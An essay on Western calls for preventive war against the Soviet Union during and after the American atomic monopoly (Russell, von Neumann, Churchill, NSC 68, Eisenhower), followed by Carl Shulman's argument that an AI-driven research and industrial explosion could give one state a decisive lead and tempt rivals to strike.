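# Preventive war in the early atomic age, and Carl Shulman on whether states would attack a rival's AI-driven industrial explosion

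## The American atomic monopoly and the calls for war, 1945 to 1950

The United States exploded the first atomic bomb at Alamogordo, New Mexico, on 16 July 1945. No other country had one until the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949, and historians call the four years between the tests the atomic monopoly. During the monopoly, and for a few years afterwards while the American lead was still large, some scientists, philosophers, politicians and officers in the West argued that the United States should go to war with the Soviet Union, or threaten to, before it grew too strong to fight. The United States did not attack. Artificial intelligence has made the episode relevant again. In 2024 the researcher Carl Shulman argued that AI and robots could let one state outgrow and disarm its rivals within a year or two, and rivals who saw that coming might have reason to strike while they still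 could.

The advocates of the 1940s were calling for a preventive war, which a state starts because it expects the balance of power to be worse later, although the other side is not about to attack. In a pre-emptive attack, by contrast, the attacker believes that the enemy is about to strike and tries to strike first. The philosopher David Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, quotes the US Defense Department's definitions, under which a pre-emptive attack requires incontrovertible evidence that an enemy attack is imminent, while a preventive war requires only the belief that war is inevitable and that delay makes it riskier. Blitz considers preventive war a dubious kind of self-defence. Nobody can be certain of a rival's intentions years ahead, and attacking a possible enemy is likely to make it a real one. Writers on the period often use "pre-emptive"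 for both, which is confusing because the Soviet Union had no atomic bomb until August 1949 and so could not have been about to launch an atomic attack.

A state that is ahead may prefer war now if it expects to lose its lead. Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 100. The stronger state would win a war today with probability 0.8, so war is worth 80 to it, minus its losses from fighting. If it waits, its rival catches up, and it then expects a settlement worth 50. War today is better than waiting only if those losses are less than 30.

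If each side would lose 20 by fighting, war is worth 60 to the stronger state and nothing to the weaker one, whose 0.2 chance of the prize is worth only the 20 it would lose. Both would do better with a deal in which the weaker state promises to take only 35 later and leave the other 65. But once the weaker state has caught up, it can get 50 and has no reason to settle for 35. The stronger state can foresee this, so it fights for 60 now rather than accept 50 later. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. A rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength, so a declining one may prefer to fight now.

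The result depends heavily on the value of 50 given to waiting. Someone who expects a second, far worse war once both sides have bombs will set that value much lower, perhaps below zero, and then even a very destructive war today can look better than waiting. The two sides could also avoid war without trusting each other's promises if inspection and outside control of the source of the rival's future strength kept it from catching up. The Baruch Plan, which the United States put to the United Nations in 1946, would have placed atomic energy everywhere under an international authority, but the Soviet government refused it.

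### Bertrand Russell's record

The best-documented case is that of Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher who had opposed the First World War and would later lead the campaign against nuclear weapons. Russell was never an absolute pacifist. According to *Russell, Einstein and the Philosophy of Non-Absolute Pacifism* (Blitz 2000), he was already writing in 1915 that wars would end when a central world government could compel obedience by force, and in 1943 he defended a "relative" pacifism, which held that very few wars are worth fighting. Once the atomic bomb existed, he thought another war might be one of those few.

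Bertrand Russell was writing his first article about the atomic bomb on 9 August 1945 when he heard the news of Nagasaki. Russell (1945), in *The Atomic Bomb*, called the human prospect "sombre beyond all precedent" and argued for forcing the creation of a world government. On 1 September he wrote to a friend, Gamel Brenan, that the only thing that could save the world was an American war on Russia within the next two years, leading to a world empire held by means of the bomb. He added that this was "a thing which I should not dream of advocating", and he did not think it would happen.

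Seven weeks later he was advocating something close to it. Ray Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, counted more than a dozen public statements by Russell on Russia and war between 1945 and 1948. One of the earliest, in the magazine *Cavalcade* on 20 October 1945, proposed a confederation with a monopoly of serious armaments, which the Soviet Union would be invited to join. If it still refused after time to think, war would be justified, and a pretext "would not be difficult to find". Russell set four conditions: the holdout had to be beyond peaceful persuasion, the war had to be winnable without exhausting the victors, the world government had to be democratic, and the purpose had to be a system in which wars were less likely. He largely assumed the war could be won, although the American arsenal was then small. The article also proposed a modest fallback that most commentators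 skip, in which the United States would keep its monopoly and protect any country willing to ally with it and make no bombs of its own.

Russell's proposal changed little through 1946 and 1947, except that the demand was now the Baruch Plan. In December 1947 he told the Royal Empire Society in London that a strong enough alliance could say to Russia, "if you will not join us we shall go to war with you". He was inclined to think that Russia would give in. In another speech that year he called this highly probable, and added that if Russia refused, only one side would have atomic bombs in a war fought in the next year or two. The Otago Daily Times' *Russo-American War Would Bring the End of Western Europe* (1947) reported his lecture in Amsterdam that October. He predicted there that once Russia had a stock of bombs, a war would put Russian troops in western Europe, with American aircraft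 bombing the Continent and Russian aircraft bombing Britain.

In 1948 Russell lost confidence that the Soviets would back down. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February, and Soviet pressure on Berlin began soon after. In March Russell again recommended threatening war but offered "no opinion" on whether it would work. In May he wrote privately to Walter Marseille, a psychiatrist in Berkeley, that a war would leave western Europe lost to civilisation for centuries but would still be worth fighting. "I do not think the Russians will yield without war", he wrote, though he hoped he was wrong.

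Russell got into trouble for an answer he gave on 20 November 1948, after a talk at Westminster School in London. Someone asked what chance Britain would have of surviving another war. Russell answered that if Soviet policy continued as it was, there were three possibilities: war before Russia had atomic bombs, ending fairly quickly in a Western victory; war afterwards, ending in victory after frightful carnage; or submission. He ruled out submission and thought the choice between the other two was clear. The next day's *Observer* had the headline "Fight Before Russia Finds Atom Bomb". Lord Lawson, a pupil at the school who later became chancellor of the exchequer, remembered more than fifty years later that Russell had called for an American nuclear attack. The condition about Soviet policy is in italics in the printed text, and Blitz found that Russell asked for them when he corrected the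 typescript. In the talk itself, Russell had recommended strengthening the Western alliance in the hope that Moscow would see it could not win a war.

He made the argument once more on 3 September 1949, after the Berlin blockade had ended. He wrote in *The New Leader* that the West should insist on international control "even to the point of war, if necessary", while it still had the advantage. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb five days earlier, but the West did not yet know.

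A week after the Westminster talk, Russell wrote to *The Observer* to deny that he had urged immediate war. He said he had urged only a readiness to use force that Russia could not mistake. In his Nobel lecture of December 1950, he joked that anyone advocating preventive war should spend two hours a day in a pool with mechanical sharks. In 1951 he conceded in the *New Statesman* that at the time of the Baruch Plan he had thought threats might persuade the Russians to agree. In 1953 he told *The Nation* that the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war was "a Communist invention". Marseille published Russell's letter of May 1948 a year later.

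In March 1959 the BBC interviewer John Freeman asked Russell whether he had in recent years advocated preventive war against Soviet Russia. Jones (1996), in *Safety and survival*, a letter to *The Spectator*, gives the answer as it is usually quoted: "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it." Russell went on to say that he had not advocated a nuclear war. He said he had wanted great pressure put on Russia to accept the Baruch Plan and had thought it might be necessary to go to war if Russia kept refusing, but had believed Russia would probably give way. He also said that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called".

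Two months later Russell said he had made the 1953 denial because he had completely forgotten ever favouring such threats. Perkins rightly finds this hard to believe, because Russell's 1953 letter pointed readers to his 1951 letter, in which he admits having favoured them. Perkins suspects that Russell had actually forgotten the letter to Marseille, and that when it surfaced he admitted only to favouring threats, the milder offence. Blitz thinks that Russell, old and worn down by critics, began to misdescribe views he had earlier described correctly.

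### Advocating a war or advocating a threat

Perkins and Blitz agree on nearly all of the texts but disagree about what to call them. Their underlying disagreement is about what makes such a proposal blameworthy.

Perkins distinguishes three positions: urging immediate war whatever Moscow does, urging war unless Moscow accepts international control while thinking it probably will, and issuing the same ultimatum while thinking it probably won't. He finds no statement in which Russell urged war unconditionally. Russell's public statements from 1945 to 1947 were ultimatums he expected to succeed, and the Marseille letter is the one clear case of an ultimatum he expected to fail. Perkins still counts these ultimatums as advocacy of preventive war, but in a conditional form that is less bellicose than Russell's critics claim.

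Blitz denies that Russell advocated preventive war at all. Russell wanted peace through world government and recommended a threat as the means. Blitz compares him to a police officer who threatens a suspect with the death penalty to get a confession, unlike a prosecutor who asks for it after the verdict because he wants the execution. Blitz also holds that Russell's estimate of Soviet compliance does not settle whether he advocated war. In *Horizon* in April 1948, Russell ranked a stable division of the world first, an early war ending in American victory second, a Russian victory third and an inconclusive war last. He said there that he expected war, but he still preferred the peaceful outcome.

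Perkins, in *Russell and Preventive War*, replied that he did not much care about the label, so long as everyone understood that a Soviet refusal would have meant war. Blitz's wording, that the West should "conditionally threaten war" if Russia rejects the Baruch Plan, suggests that Moscow had nothing worse than a threat to fear, but Russell meant to carry the threat out. Perkins also insisted that it matters morally which answer Russell expected from the Soviets. Someone who recommends a plan expecting it to start a war might as well be recommending war, which is not true of someone who expects the same plan to avoid one. The *Horizon* article does not support Blitz here, because it contains no ultimatum, only a call for a show of strength. Blitz also had not explained why Russell later described the Marseille letter as if he had expected the Russians to yield.

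Perkins seems to have the stronger argument. The chance that an ultimatum leads to war is the chance that the other side refuses it. If that chance is nine in ten rather than one in ten, making the threat conditional hardly matters, and by May 1948 Russell's position was somewhere near that. Blitz is right that Russell's earlier statements differed from a call to start bombing, but it is less clear that Russell had good grounds in 1946 or 1947 for expecting the Soviet Union to back down. Douglas Lackey, another Russell scholar, thought the ultimatum was barely conditional because it asked the Soviet Union to give up its sovereignty. Perkins answers that it covered only the right to arm and make war, and that a communist government could have accepted it and stayed communist. Perkins may be right, though it is not obvious that Stalin would have seen the difference. Blitz also notes that Russell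 never addressed the 1947 warning by the American diplomat George Kennan that open threats could leave the Soviet government unable to back down even when that was the sensible choice. If Kennan was right, the ultimatum was likely to end in war.

### John von Neumann's remark

John von Neumann, the Hungarian-born mathematician who helped to design the implosion bomb and co-founded game theory, offered Moscow no way out in the remark for which he is remembered in this debate: "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" He is supposed to have added that if you said five o'clock, he would say why not one o'clock. Blitz traced the quotation from William Poundstone's book *Prisoner's Dilemma*, through an earlier biography by Steve Heims, to the journalist Clay Blair. Blair (1957), *Passing of a Great Mind*, is an obituary published in *Life* on 25 February 1957, the month von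 Neumann died. Blair writes that von Neumann "was remarking" this in 1950 but does not say to whom. American Heritage's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a short notice of Poundstone's book, says that *Life* printed the words in 1950, when in fact they appeared seven years later as a recollection.

By 1950 the Soviet Union had tested a bomb, so the remark cannot be a call to strike before it had one. Blair also writes that after the defeat of the Axis von Neumann urged the United States to build more powerful atomic weapons and use them before the Soviets could develop their own. That may well be true, but it is a journalist's paraphrase, and the only words of von Neumann's that Blair attaches to it are that with the Russians "it is not a question of whether but when". According to Blair, von Neumann reasoned much as Russell did, that the world had grown too small for independent nations, that world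 government was inevitable, and that it could not come while Soviet communism held half the globe.

Time's *Background For War* (1950) set out the case for war after the monopoly had ended, in the same year that the Truman administration rejected preventive war in a policy paper. It argued that American superiority would never again be as great in practice, even if the United States kept building more bombs each month than the Soviet Union, because extra bombs add nothing past a certain number. A couple of hundred Soviet bombs would be enough to wreck the centres of American industry, and military men thought the Soviet Union might soon have that many. The commitment problem remained after the monopoly ended because America's practical advantage was still shrinking.

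In *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur*, Field (2014) attributes a different argument to von Neumann, based on the Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, each of two players does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but if both attack, both end up worse off than if neither had. If the game is played once by players who care only about themselves, the only solution is to strike first. Field notes that this conclusion hardly depends on which side is stronger, so the argument is not really about a closing window. It does require a first strike to have a real chance of destroying the enemy's forces or its will to retaliate. If enough bombers would survive to retaliate, attacking a rival that is holding back may be worse than holding back too, and the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma. The remark that Blair printed does not show which of these arguments von Neumann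 had in mind.

The usual source for von Neumann's own public words is his confirmation hearing for the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme. The New York Times' *Dr. von Neumann Backed for A.E.C* (1955) recorded the Senate group's unanimous approval on 9 March 1955. By the usual account, he described himself in his testimony as violently anti-communist and a good deal more militaristic than most people. That fits the 1950 remark, but it describes his outlook and is not a call for war.

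### An ultimatum, a strike or a war

Others closer to power thought along similar lines. The historian Gentile found that preventive war became a widespread idea in American postwar planning, but that leaders were often cryptic about it because it violated the ideal of never striking first. We therefore need to distinguish whether each advocate wanted an ultimatum, a limited strike or a general war. An ultimatum leaves the other side a way to avoid war. A limited strike attacks particular targets, in this case the plants that make bombs, and leaves the government standing. A general war aims to defeat the state. A limited strike can become a general war if the victim fights back, and the Red Army was in the middle of Germany.

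General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, is the clearest example of someone who contemplated only a limited strike. His 1946 memorandum opens the documents in the State Department's *Foreign policy aspects of United States development of atomic energy*. In the passage that historians quote, he wrote that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would let no country outside its firm alliances make atomic weapons, and would destroy the capacity of any that tried before it became a threat. Groves did not call for regime change or world government, and he stopped somewhat short of recommending the strike, since he was describing what a more ruthless country would do.

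Winston Churchill, by then leader of the opposition in Britain, wanted to give the Soviet Union an ultimatum backed by the threat of a general atomic attack. The American ambassador in London reported his conversations with Churchill in a private letter to Washington in April 1948. According to Douglas (1948), in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Douglas) to the Under Secretary*, Churchill believed that war would become certain once the Soviet Union had the bomb, and that the time had come to tell Moscow to leave Berlin and eastern Germany and withdraw to the Polish frontier, or "we will raze their cities". Churchill's ultimatum, as the ambassador reported it, was about territory rather than the bomb itself, which had been the target of Russell's. Stalin could therefore have met Churchill's terms and still built the weapon that Churchill thought would make war certain.

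## Why the United States did not strike, 1945 to 1954

Most of those who called for war or an ultimatum assumed that the United States would win. Victory was doubtful before 1950 because the American atomic arsenal was very small. The American figures below come from counts the US government later declassified, and the Soviet figures are estimates by outside researchers.

| Year | American bombs | Soviet bombs (estimated) |
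|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |
| 1951 | 438 | 25 |
| 1952 | 841 | 50 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 120 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 150 |

President Truman himself got no formal count of the atomic bombs until April 1947. Bombs of the Nagasaki type were stored in parts, and about forty men needed two days to assemble one. In early 1948 only some thirty B-29 bombers could carry one, and the armed forces had only a few trained assembly teams. The bombers could not fly from the United States to most Soviet targets and back, so the first of the war plans that Gentile studied relied on bases in Britain, Egypt and India. An attack therefore needed the cooperation of other governments, above all the British. The crews were not ready either. In January 1949 General Curtis LeMay, the new head of the long-range bomber force, ordered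 a mock attack on Dayton, Ohio, and he later recalled that not one aircraft had finished the mission as briefed.

In October 1948 the secretary of defense, James Forrestal, asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, what an atomic offensive would achieve. They gave the question to a committee of six officers under an Air Force general, H. R. Harmon. The committee's May 1949 report, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, by Harmon, Rice and colleagues, assessed the existing plan to attack seventy target areas with atomic bombs in about thirty days. The committee expected the attacks to cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, though not permanently, and to kill up to 2.7 million of the 28 million people in the target cities. The Soviet Union had lost about ten times as many people in the Second World War without surrendering. The committee concluded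 that the attacks would not by themselves make the Soviet Union surrender or critically weaken its leaders' control of the population. It expected them to confirm for most Soviet citizens what their government had told them about foreign powers, and to increase their will to fight.

The committee assumed in these estimates that every bomb would reach its target, because its instructions excluded the question of whether the bombers would get through. The damage figures are therefore closer to an upper limit on what the first month could have achieved. The Joint Chiefs accepted most of the report but described the psychological findings as informed opinion on an "abstruse and controversial matter", which seems fair. Harmon's committee found that an opening atomic attack could not by itself end a war with the Soviet Union, but it called the bomb the only means of quickly doing serious damage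 to the Soviet war economy and urged preparations to deliver as many bombs as possible.

The rest of the war would have gone badly for America's allies. Harmon and colleagues found that the atomic offensive would not seriously impair the Soviet army's ability to advance quickly into western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, and that fuel shortages would slow it only later. According to Gentile, American planners by 1948 hoped to make a fighting retreat to the Rhine and hold the Soviets there. A preventive war to protect American cities from a future attack would therefore probably have begun with the loss of much of western Europe, whose governments had not asked for such a war.

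### What American intelligence knew

A limited strike on the Soviet atomic plants, of the kind General Groves had contemplated, would have needed far fewer bombs than a general war. But the Air Force would have had to know where the plants were and roughly when they would produce a weapon.

American estimates put the first Soviet atomic bomb too late, which favoured waiting. Groves had thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years, though some of the scientists who advised the government expected it to take only a few. In July 1948 the Central Intelligence Agency put the earliest possible date at mid-1950 and the most probable one at mid-1953. It repeated those dates in a paper of 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test and after an American aircraft had collected radioactive debris from it over the Pacific. Truman announced the test on 23 September. Officials who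 relied on these estimates had little reason to decide in 1948 whether to fight for a monopoly they expected to keep until 1953, and it ended before they thought the decision was due.

They knew even less about the sites. The Soviet interior was closed to foreigners, and target planners relied heavily on captured German photographs and the accounts of returning prisoners of war. Regular aerial photography began only in 1956, with the U-2 spy plane. The annexes to Harmon and colleagues cover known Soviet plants for steel, synthetic rubber, aircraft and machine tools, as well as petroleum, electric power and railways, but none is devoted to atomic plants. The planners were preparing to wreck a war economy, much as they had tried to do in Germany and Japan. Gentile shows that the Joint Chiefs gave more attention to blunting a Soviet atomic attack only after the Soviet test of 1949. Even a successful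 raid would have left behind the Soviet scientists who knew how to build a bomb.

### Matthews, Anderson and the objections to striking first

Few officials would even say in public that they favoured preventive war. The ideal of never striking first, which the memory of Pearl Harbor had strengthened, explains their reluctance better than weakness or ignorance does. Some officers responded by trying to redefine aggression so that an American first strike would count as self-defence. General Orvil Anderson, main author of a US Strategic Bombing Survey report on the air campaign against Japan, argued in it that an enemy who builds a force intended to destroy America has already committed an act of war.

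The board that evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini also called for a revision of "traditional attitudes toward what constitutes acts of aggression", according to Gentile. Its final report of December 1947 proposed this so that the United States could use offensive measures before an enemy did it serious damage. The Joint Chiefs sent the report to Truman with the relevant paragraphs in brackets. They did not try to discredit the idea, and told him that the decision was political and therefore his. Forrestal's covering letter explained that the passages concerned legislation to redefine aggression. Under this legislation, the president would have a duty, after consulting the cabinet, to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an atomic attack. Forrestal's use of "retaliation" for an attack on an enemy that had not yet acted suggests that he found the subject awkward. The proposal did not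 change United States policy.

Two men spoke openly of preventive war in the summer of 1950, while American troops were fighting in Korea. On 25 August the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, said in a speech at the Boston Navy Yard that the United States should be willing to pay any price for peace, "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". The State Department disowned the speech within a day or so. Truman rebuked Matthews but kept him in office until the following year, when Matthews became ambassador to Ireland. A few days after the speech, Anderson, by then commandant of the Air War College, told an Alabama newspaper that if he got the order he could "break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week", though he probably did not know where they all were. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, removed Anderson from his post. Truman said in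 a broadcast on 1 September that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

Vandenberg's decision is weaker evidence of what American leaders privately believed than it appears. According to Gentile, Vandenberg acted because Anderson had publicly challenged the official policy of containment and frightened the American people. Anderson had been teaching much the same doctrine to officers since 1947 without losing his job. Bernard Brodie, a leading civilian strategist, later wrote to Anderson that the incident had put his view before the country more forcefully than would otherwise have been possible.

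The fullest official case against preventive war is in *NSC 68*, a secret review of American strategy after the Soviet test. A team under Paul Nitze, the head of policy planning at the State Department, wrote it for the National Security Council a few months earlier, in the spring of 1950. *NSC 68* conceded that advocates of war had one powerful argument, that free countries might never mobilise fully except under the pressure of war. It still rejected preventive war, first for military reasons close to Harmon's: atomic attacks alone would probably not make Moscow capitulate, and the Soviet army could still dominate most or all of Eurasia. It then argued that responsibility for a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive" at home. Many people, especially in western Europe, would doubt that the war was just, so even a victorious United States would struggle to build a stable international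 order. Military victory would also bring it little closer to winning the ideological conflict.

NSC 68 said that these moral and political considerations ruled out an attack unless a Soviet blow was "on its way or about to be delivered". In that case, it favored a pre-emptive attack, if possible before the Soviet blow landed. NSC 68 also said that the United States was not prepared to threaten to use its atomic superiority to force the Soviet Union into acceptable agreements. The government had thus set aside the sort of ultimatum that Russell had wanted, as well as the war that might have followed.

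### An alternative to fighting

Preventive war was easier for the United States to reject because it had an alternative. George Kennan argued in 1947 that patient containment of Soviet expansion would eventually lead to the break-up or mellowing of Soviet power. If he was right, waiting favored the United States, and it had little motive for preventive war.

Nitze's team was much more worried about time. They thought American military power was declining relative to the Soviet Union's and feared that the position might become disastrous by 1954. But they did not think the decline was inevitable. The American economy was almost four times the size of the Soviet one ($255 billion against $65 billion in 1949), and the United States spent only about 6 per cent of its output on the armed forces, against 14 per cent in the Soviet Union. NSC 68 therefore recommended a rapid build-up, protected by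 the remaining atomic superiority, to postpone the dangerous date. Such a build-up directly addresses the commitment problem, because a state that can stop its own decline has less reason to fight now. After war broke out in Korea, the Truman administration paid for the build-up, and the atomic stockpile roughly quadrupled between 1950 and 1953.

Victory was also unattractive. Nitze's team considered a desperate surprise attack that a future, isolated America might make after the Soviet Union had overrun Eurasia. They wrote of the "appalling tasks" of restoring order afterwards, and judged success so unlikely that reason called for other means. In June 1954 President Eisenhower, who had governed the American zone of Germany in 1945, asked a group of senior officers to imagine that they had won and that everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok lay wrecked, without government or communications,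 "an area of starvation and disaster". He asked them what the civilised world would do about it. None of the public proposals of the 1940s dealt with this problem well. Russell's world government came closest, but it is hard to see who would have administered Soviet territory under it.

### The debate under Eisenhower

The question of preventive war came up again in 1953, in a more serious form. The United States had tested a hydrogen device in November 1952, and in August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb that used some of the same reactions. In October the National Security Council concluded in NSC 162/2, Eisenhower's first full statement of basic strategy, that the Soviet Union could already seriously damage the United States with bombers on one-way missions, and might soon be able to deal it a crippling blow.

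On 8 September 1953, a month after the Soviet test, Eisenhower wrote a memorandum to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles. If the Soviet leaders understood what the new weapons could do and still refused international control, Eisenhower reasoned, Americans had to assume that the Soviets were considering using the weapons aggressively. The United States would then have to be constantly ready to inflict greater losses on the Soviet Union than the Soviets could inflict in return. If that contest went on indefinitely, he thought, the cost would drive the country either to war or to some form of dictatorship. In those circumstances the government would have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it "to initiate war at the most propitious moment that we could designate".

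Historians disagree about how much weight to give that sentence. It concludes a series of hypotheticals in a memorandum about how to explain the danger to the public, and within days Eisenhower suggested that the nuclear powers contribute fissile material to a common pool for peaceful use. That idea became his "Atoms for Peace" speech in December. He had also scribbled, while listening to a proposal for rolling back Soviet power, that global war as a defence of freedom was "almost" a contradiction in terms. Most historians conclude that he rejected preventive war, and they are probably right. But the memorandum shows that a president could still raise the question in private as a matter of duty, four years after the monopoly had ended.

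Parts of the armed forces went further. *The Coming National Crisis*, an Air Force study of August 1953, warned that the country would soon be in a militarily unmanageable position and would have to make a choice before then. At the Air War College, a team under Colonel Raymond Sleeper worked in 1953 and 1954 on Project Control, a plan to use American air superiority to make escalating demands on the Soviet Union, starting with flights over its territory. Critics in the State Department thought this amounted to preventive war. In the spring of 1954, a study group working for the Joint Chiefs proposed that the United States consider deliberately bringing on a war before Soviet hydrogen weapons became a serious threat. General Matthew Ridgway, the Army chief of staff, objected that this was contrary to every principle on which the nation had been founded.

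Eisenhower told reporters in August 1954 that he would not even listen seriously to anyone who proposed a preventive war. In December his planning staff put the rejection into a draft of basic policy (National Security Council 1954). They wrote that the United States had no foreseeable way to stop the growth of Soviet nuclear power except by agreement or large-scale military action, and that starting such action was unacceptable to both the United States and its major allies. The country "must reject the concept of preventive war or acts intended to provoke war". Bracketed text in the draft would also have had the United States give up some merely provocative actions, partly because Soviet leaders might decide to start a war themselves if they thought America was bent on one. The National Security Council adopted the rejection in January 1955 and repeated it in a later statement of basic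 policy.

### How strong was the temptation?

For a long time historians treated the advocates of preventive war as a fringe. Marc Trachtenberg challenged this view in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89), an article named after the idea that nuclear superiority was losing its value and had to be used soon or not at all. He found preventive-war thinking among officers, senators, journalists and strategists throughout the period from 1945 to 1954. He also argued that the shifting military balance shaped ordinary policy. American leaders were cautious in 1950 and 1951, when they felt weak, and became more willing to risk a wider war in Korea and elsewhere once the build-up had restored their advantage. On this reading, the prospect of losing that advantage could influence them even if they did not intend a preventive war.

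Reviewers of a later collection of Trachtenberg's essays debated the claim in *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1* (Jervis, Betts and colleagues, 2012). The political scientist Richard Betts did not dispute the evidence, and praised Trachtenberg for admitting that research had changed his mind about how common such motives were. But Betts thought Trachtenberg gave too little weight to the difference between preventive and pre-emptive war, and explained the temptation more forcefully than he explained why it was a bad idea. The historian Jost Dülffer replied that striking the Soviet Union first had been only a secondary option, which never materialised. Robert Jervis, who introduced the exchange, questioned more broadly Trachtenberg's method of assembling scattered evidence into a coherent policy, since leaders often improvise and contradict themselves.

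Trachtenberg answered that nobody should rule out preventive war as a matter of principle and that the usual pat answers were inadequate. This addresses Betts's complaint about tone better than his distinction between preventive and pre-emptive war. NATO strategy in the 1950s strongly emphasized attacking very fast, even pre-emptively, once war seemed certain, but NSC 68 had permitted exactly that while forbidding preventive war, so the emphasis on speed is weak evidence of any appetite for preventive war. The bracketed paragraphs of 1947, the memorandum of 1953 and the study of 1954 are better evidence for Trachtenberg, because in each case people close to power were considering preventive war itself. Truman later wrote that you do not "prevent" anything by war except peace, but Gentile, who supports Trachtenberg on this point, thinks that such recollections project the later doctrine of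 deterrence back onto years when military planners were mainly thinking about how to win.

Trachtenberg also argues that Franklin Roosevelt deliberately put the United States on a collision course with Japan in 1941 because the public would not accept a war started as an act of policy. Betts finds this hard to accept. If Trachtenberg is right, though, leaders could satisfy the norm against striking first by getting the other side to fire first, and the 1954 ban on "acts intended to provoke war" ruled out a real way around it.

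Weakness alone cannot explain why the United States did not strike. Between 1948 and 1953 its nuclear stockpile grew more than twentyfold and its means of delivery improved enormously, yet it still did not attack. But the Soviet Union was arming too. By 1953 it had perhaps 120 bombs and the beginnings of a second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own. The United States had a poor chance of winning quickly early on, and later it faced much greater losses from fighting. Either is enough to make war look worse than waiting, so comparing 1948 with 1953 cannot separate the effect of the norm against preventive war from that of fear.

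The years 1951 and 1952 are a better test. The United States then had hundreds of bombs and, from mid-1950, more than 260 aircraft to deliver them, while the Soviet Union had a few dozen bombs and could reach American cities only on one-way bomber flights. If American officials had cared only about damage to their own country, this was the time to strike, and their decision not to is some evidence that other things restrained them. The evidence is not very strong, because much of the American army was in Korea, western Europe was still exposed to invasion, and Soviet bombers could reach London. The moral objections in NSC 68 are hard to weigh for a similar reason. Nitze's team had already concluded that the attack would not work, and it is easy to object on principle to something that already looks like a mistake.

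The military obstacles probably mattered most until about 1950, and the prospect of retaliation after 1953. The norm against preventive war, the allies and the lack of any attractive plan for victory probably also discouraged a strike throughout the period. No American president ever had an easy and reliable way to disarm the Soviet Union, so we do not know whether the norm would have restrained a president who did.

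## Shulman's argument, 2011 to 2024: how an AI lead could end the balance of power

Carl Shulman has argued since at least 2011 that AI could give one state a reliable way to disarm its main rival, which no American president had in the 1940s and 1950s. In 2011 Shulman, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, wrote an abstract with Stuart Armstrong about states racing towards an intelligence explosion. An intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing progress in AI that begins once AI does the research that improves AI.

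Shulman and Armstrong did not expect robot weapons alone to upset the balance of power, because a state with inferior drones can still deter an attack with nuclear weapons. They worried more about the speed of research. If AI did twenty years' worth of ordinary weapons research in a year, a rival six months behind would face weapons ten years newer than its own. A lead of a few months could therefore span many technological generations. They thought a lead that large was much more likely than any single new generation of weapons to let the leader safely disarm a nuclear-armed rival.

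They argued that leads of months or years were plausible because the first five nuclear powers first tested bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. The Soviet Union took four years to follow the United States despite having spied on the Manhattan Project, and Britain took seven despite having taken part in it. But the comparison may overstate how long an AI lead would last. The Soviet Union still needed reactors after its spies got the designs, whereas a stolen copy of an AI system would work for anyone with enough chips to run it.

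Shulman and Armstrong also argued that a state could secure a monopoly this way while expending far fewer resources and lives than the United States would have needed to keep its atomic monopoly. They gave no figures for either monopoly, but the findings of Harmon's committee suggest that keeping the atomic one would have required enormous sacrifices. They concluded that states that distrusted each other would push their own AI research harder. They did not discuss whether the state that was behind might attack.

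### Growth without workers

Shulman added an argument about industry in a June 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can.) Today, a country that keeps building factories runs short of people to staff them, so each new factory adds less than the last. If AI could control robots well enough for them to build factories, chips and more robots, that limit would disappear. Output could then grow very fast, in an industrial explosion, until it ran into shortages of energy, land or minerals. Shulman thought it more likely than not that this transition would at least clearly begin within twenty years.

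The speed of an AI-driven industrial explosion would depend on its doubling time, the time a stock of machines takes to produce another stock of the same size. Shulman's first benchmark is the price of a chip. An H100, a leading AI chip at the time, cost about $30,000 and by his estimate could do about as much computation as a human brain, though with less memory. If it did work that earns a skilled person $100 an hour, it would pay for itself in 300 hours, or twelve and a half days. Shulman concedes that chips would cost more in a rush to expand. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips, had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and plant and equipment worth about $100 billion. To recover the whole cost of that plant and equipment in one year, it would have to raise its prices to roughly 2.4 times their level. Even if the H100's price rose by as much, the chip would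 pay for itself in about a month.

The weak point is the $100 wage, because Shulman expects AI to make skilled thinking vastly cheaper relative to physical goods. At $1 an hour, a $30,000 chip would take almost three and a half years to earn back its price. Chips would get cheaper too, so that figure is no better as a forecast. But the 300-hour figure mainly indicates how profitable the first AI workers would be, and so how hard companies and governments would push to make more of them, not how quickly a chip factory can produce another chip factory.

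His other benchmarks are closer to the physical question. Industrial robots cost $50,000 to $100,000, and with good enough software one could replace several factory workers. Shulman expects them to pay for themselves in well under a year once the technology improves. The best solar cells already return the energy used to make them in under a year, and in about two-thirds of a year in very sunny places. However, these solar figures spread the energy used to build the panel factory over the five or ten years it will run, and anyone trying to double production next year must use all of that energy up front.

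Shulman thinks AI-driven innovation could still cut the doubling time for energy to about a month, at least an eightfold improvement on two-thirds of a year. As evidence, he points out that solar panels cost about $1,800 a watt in the 1950s and cost about $1 now. But that is a fall in price, and the energy needed to make a panel may not have fallen as far.

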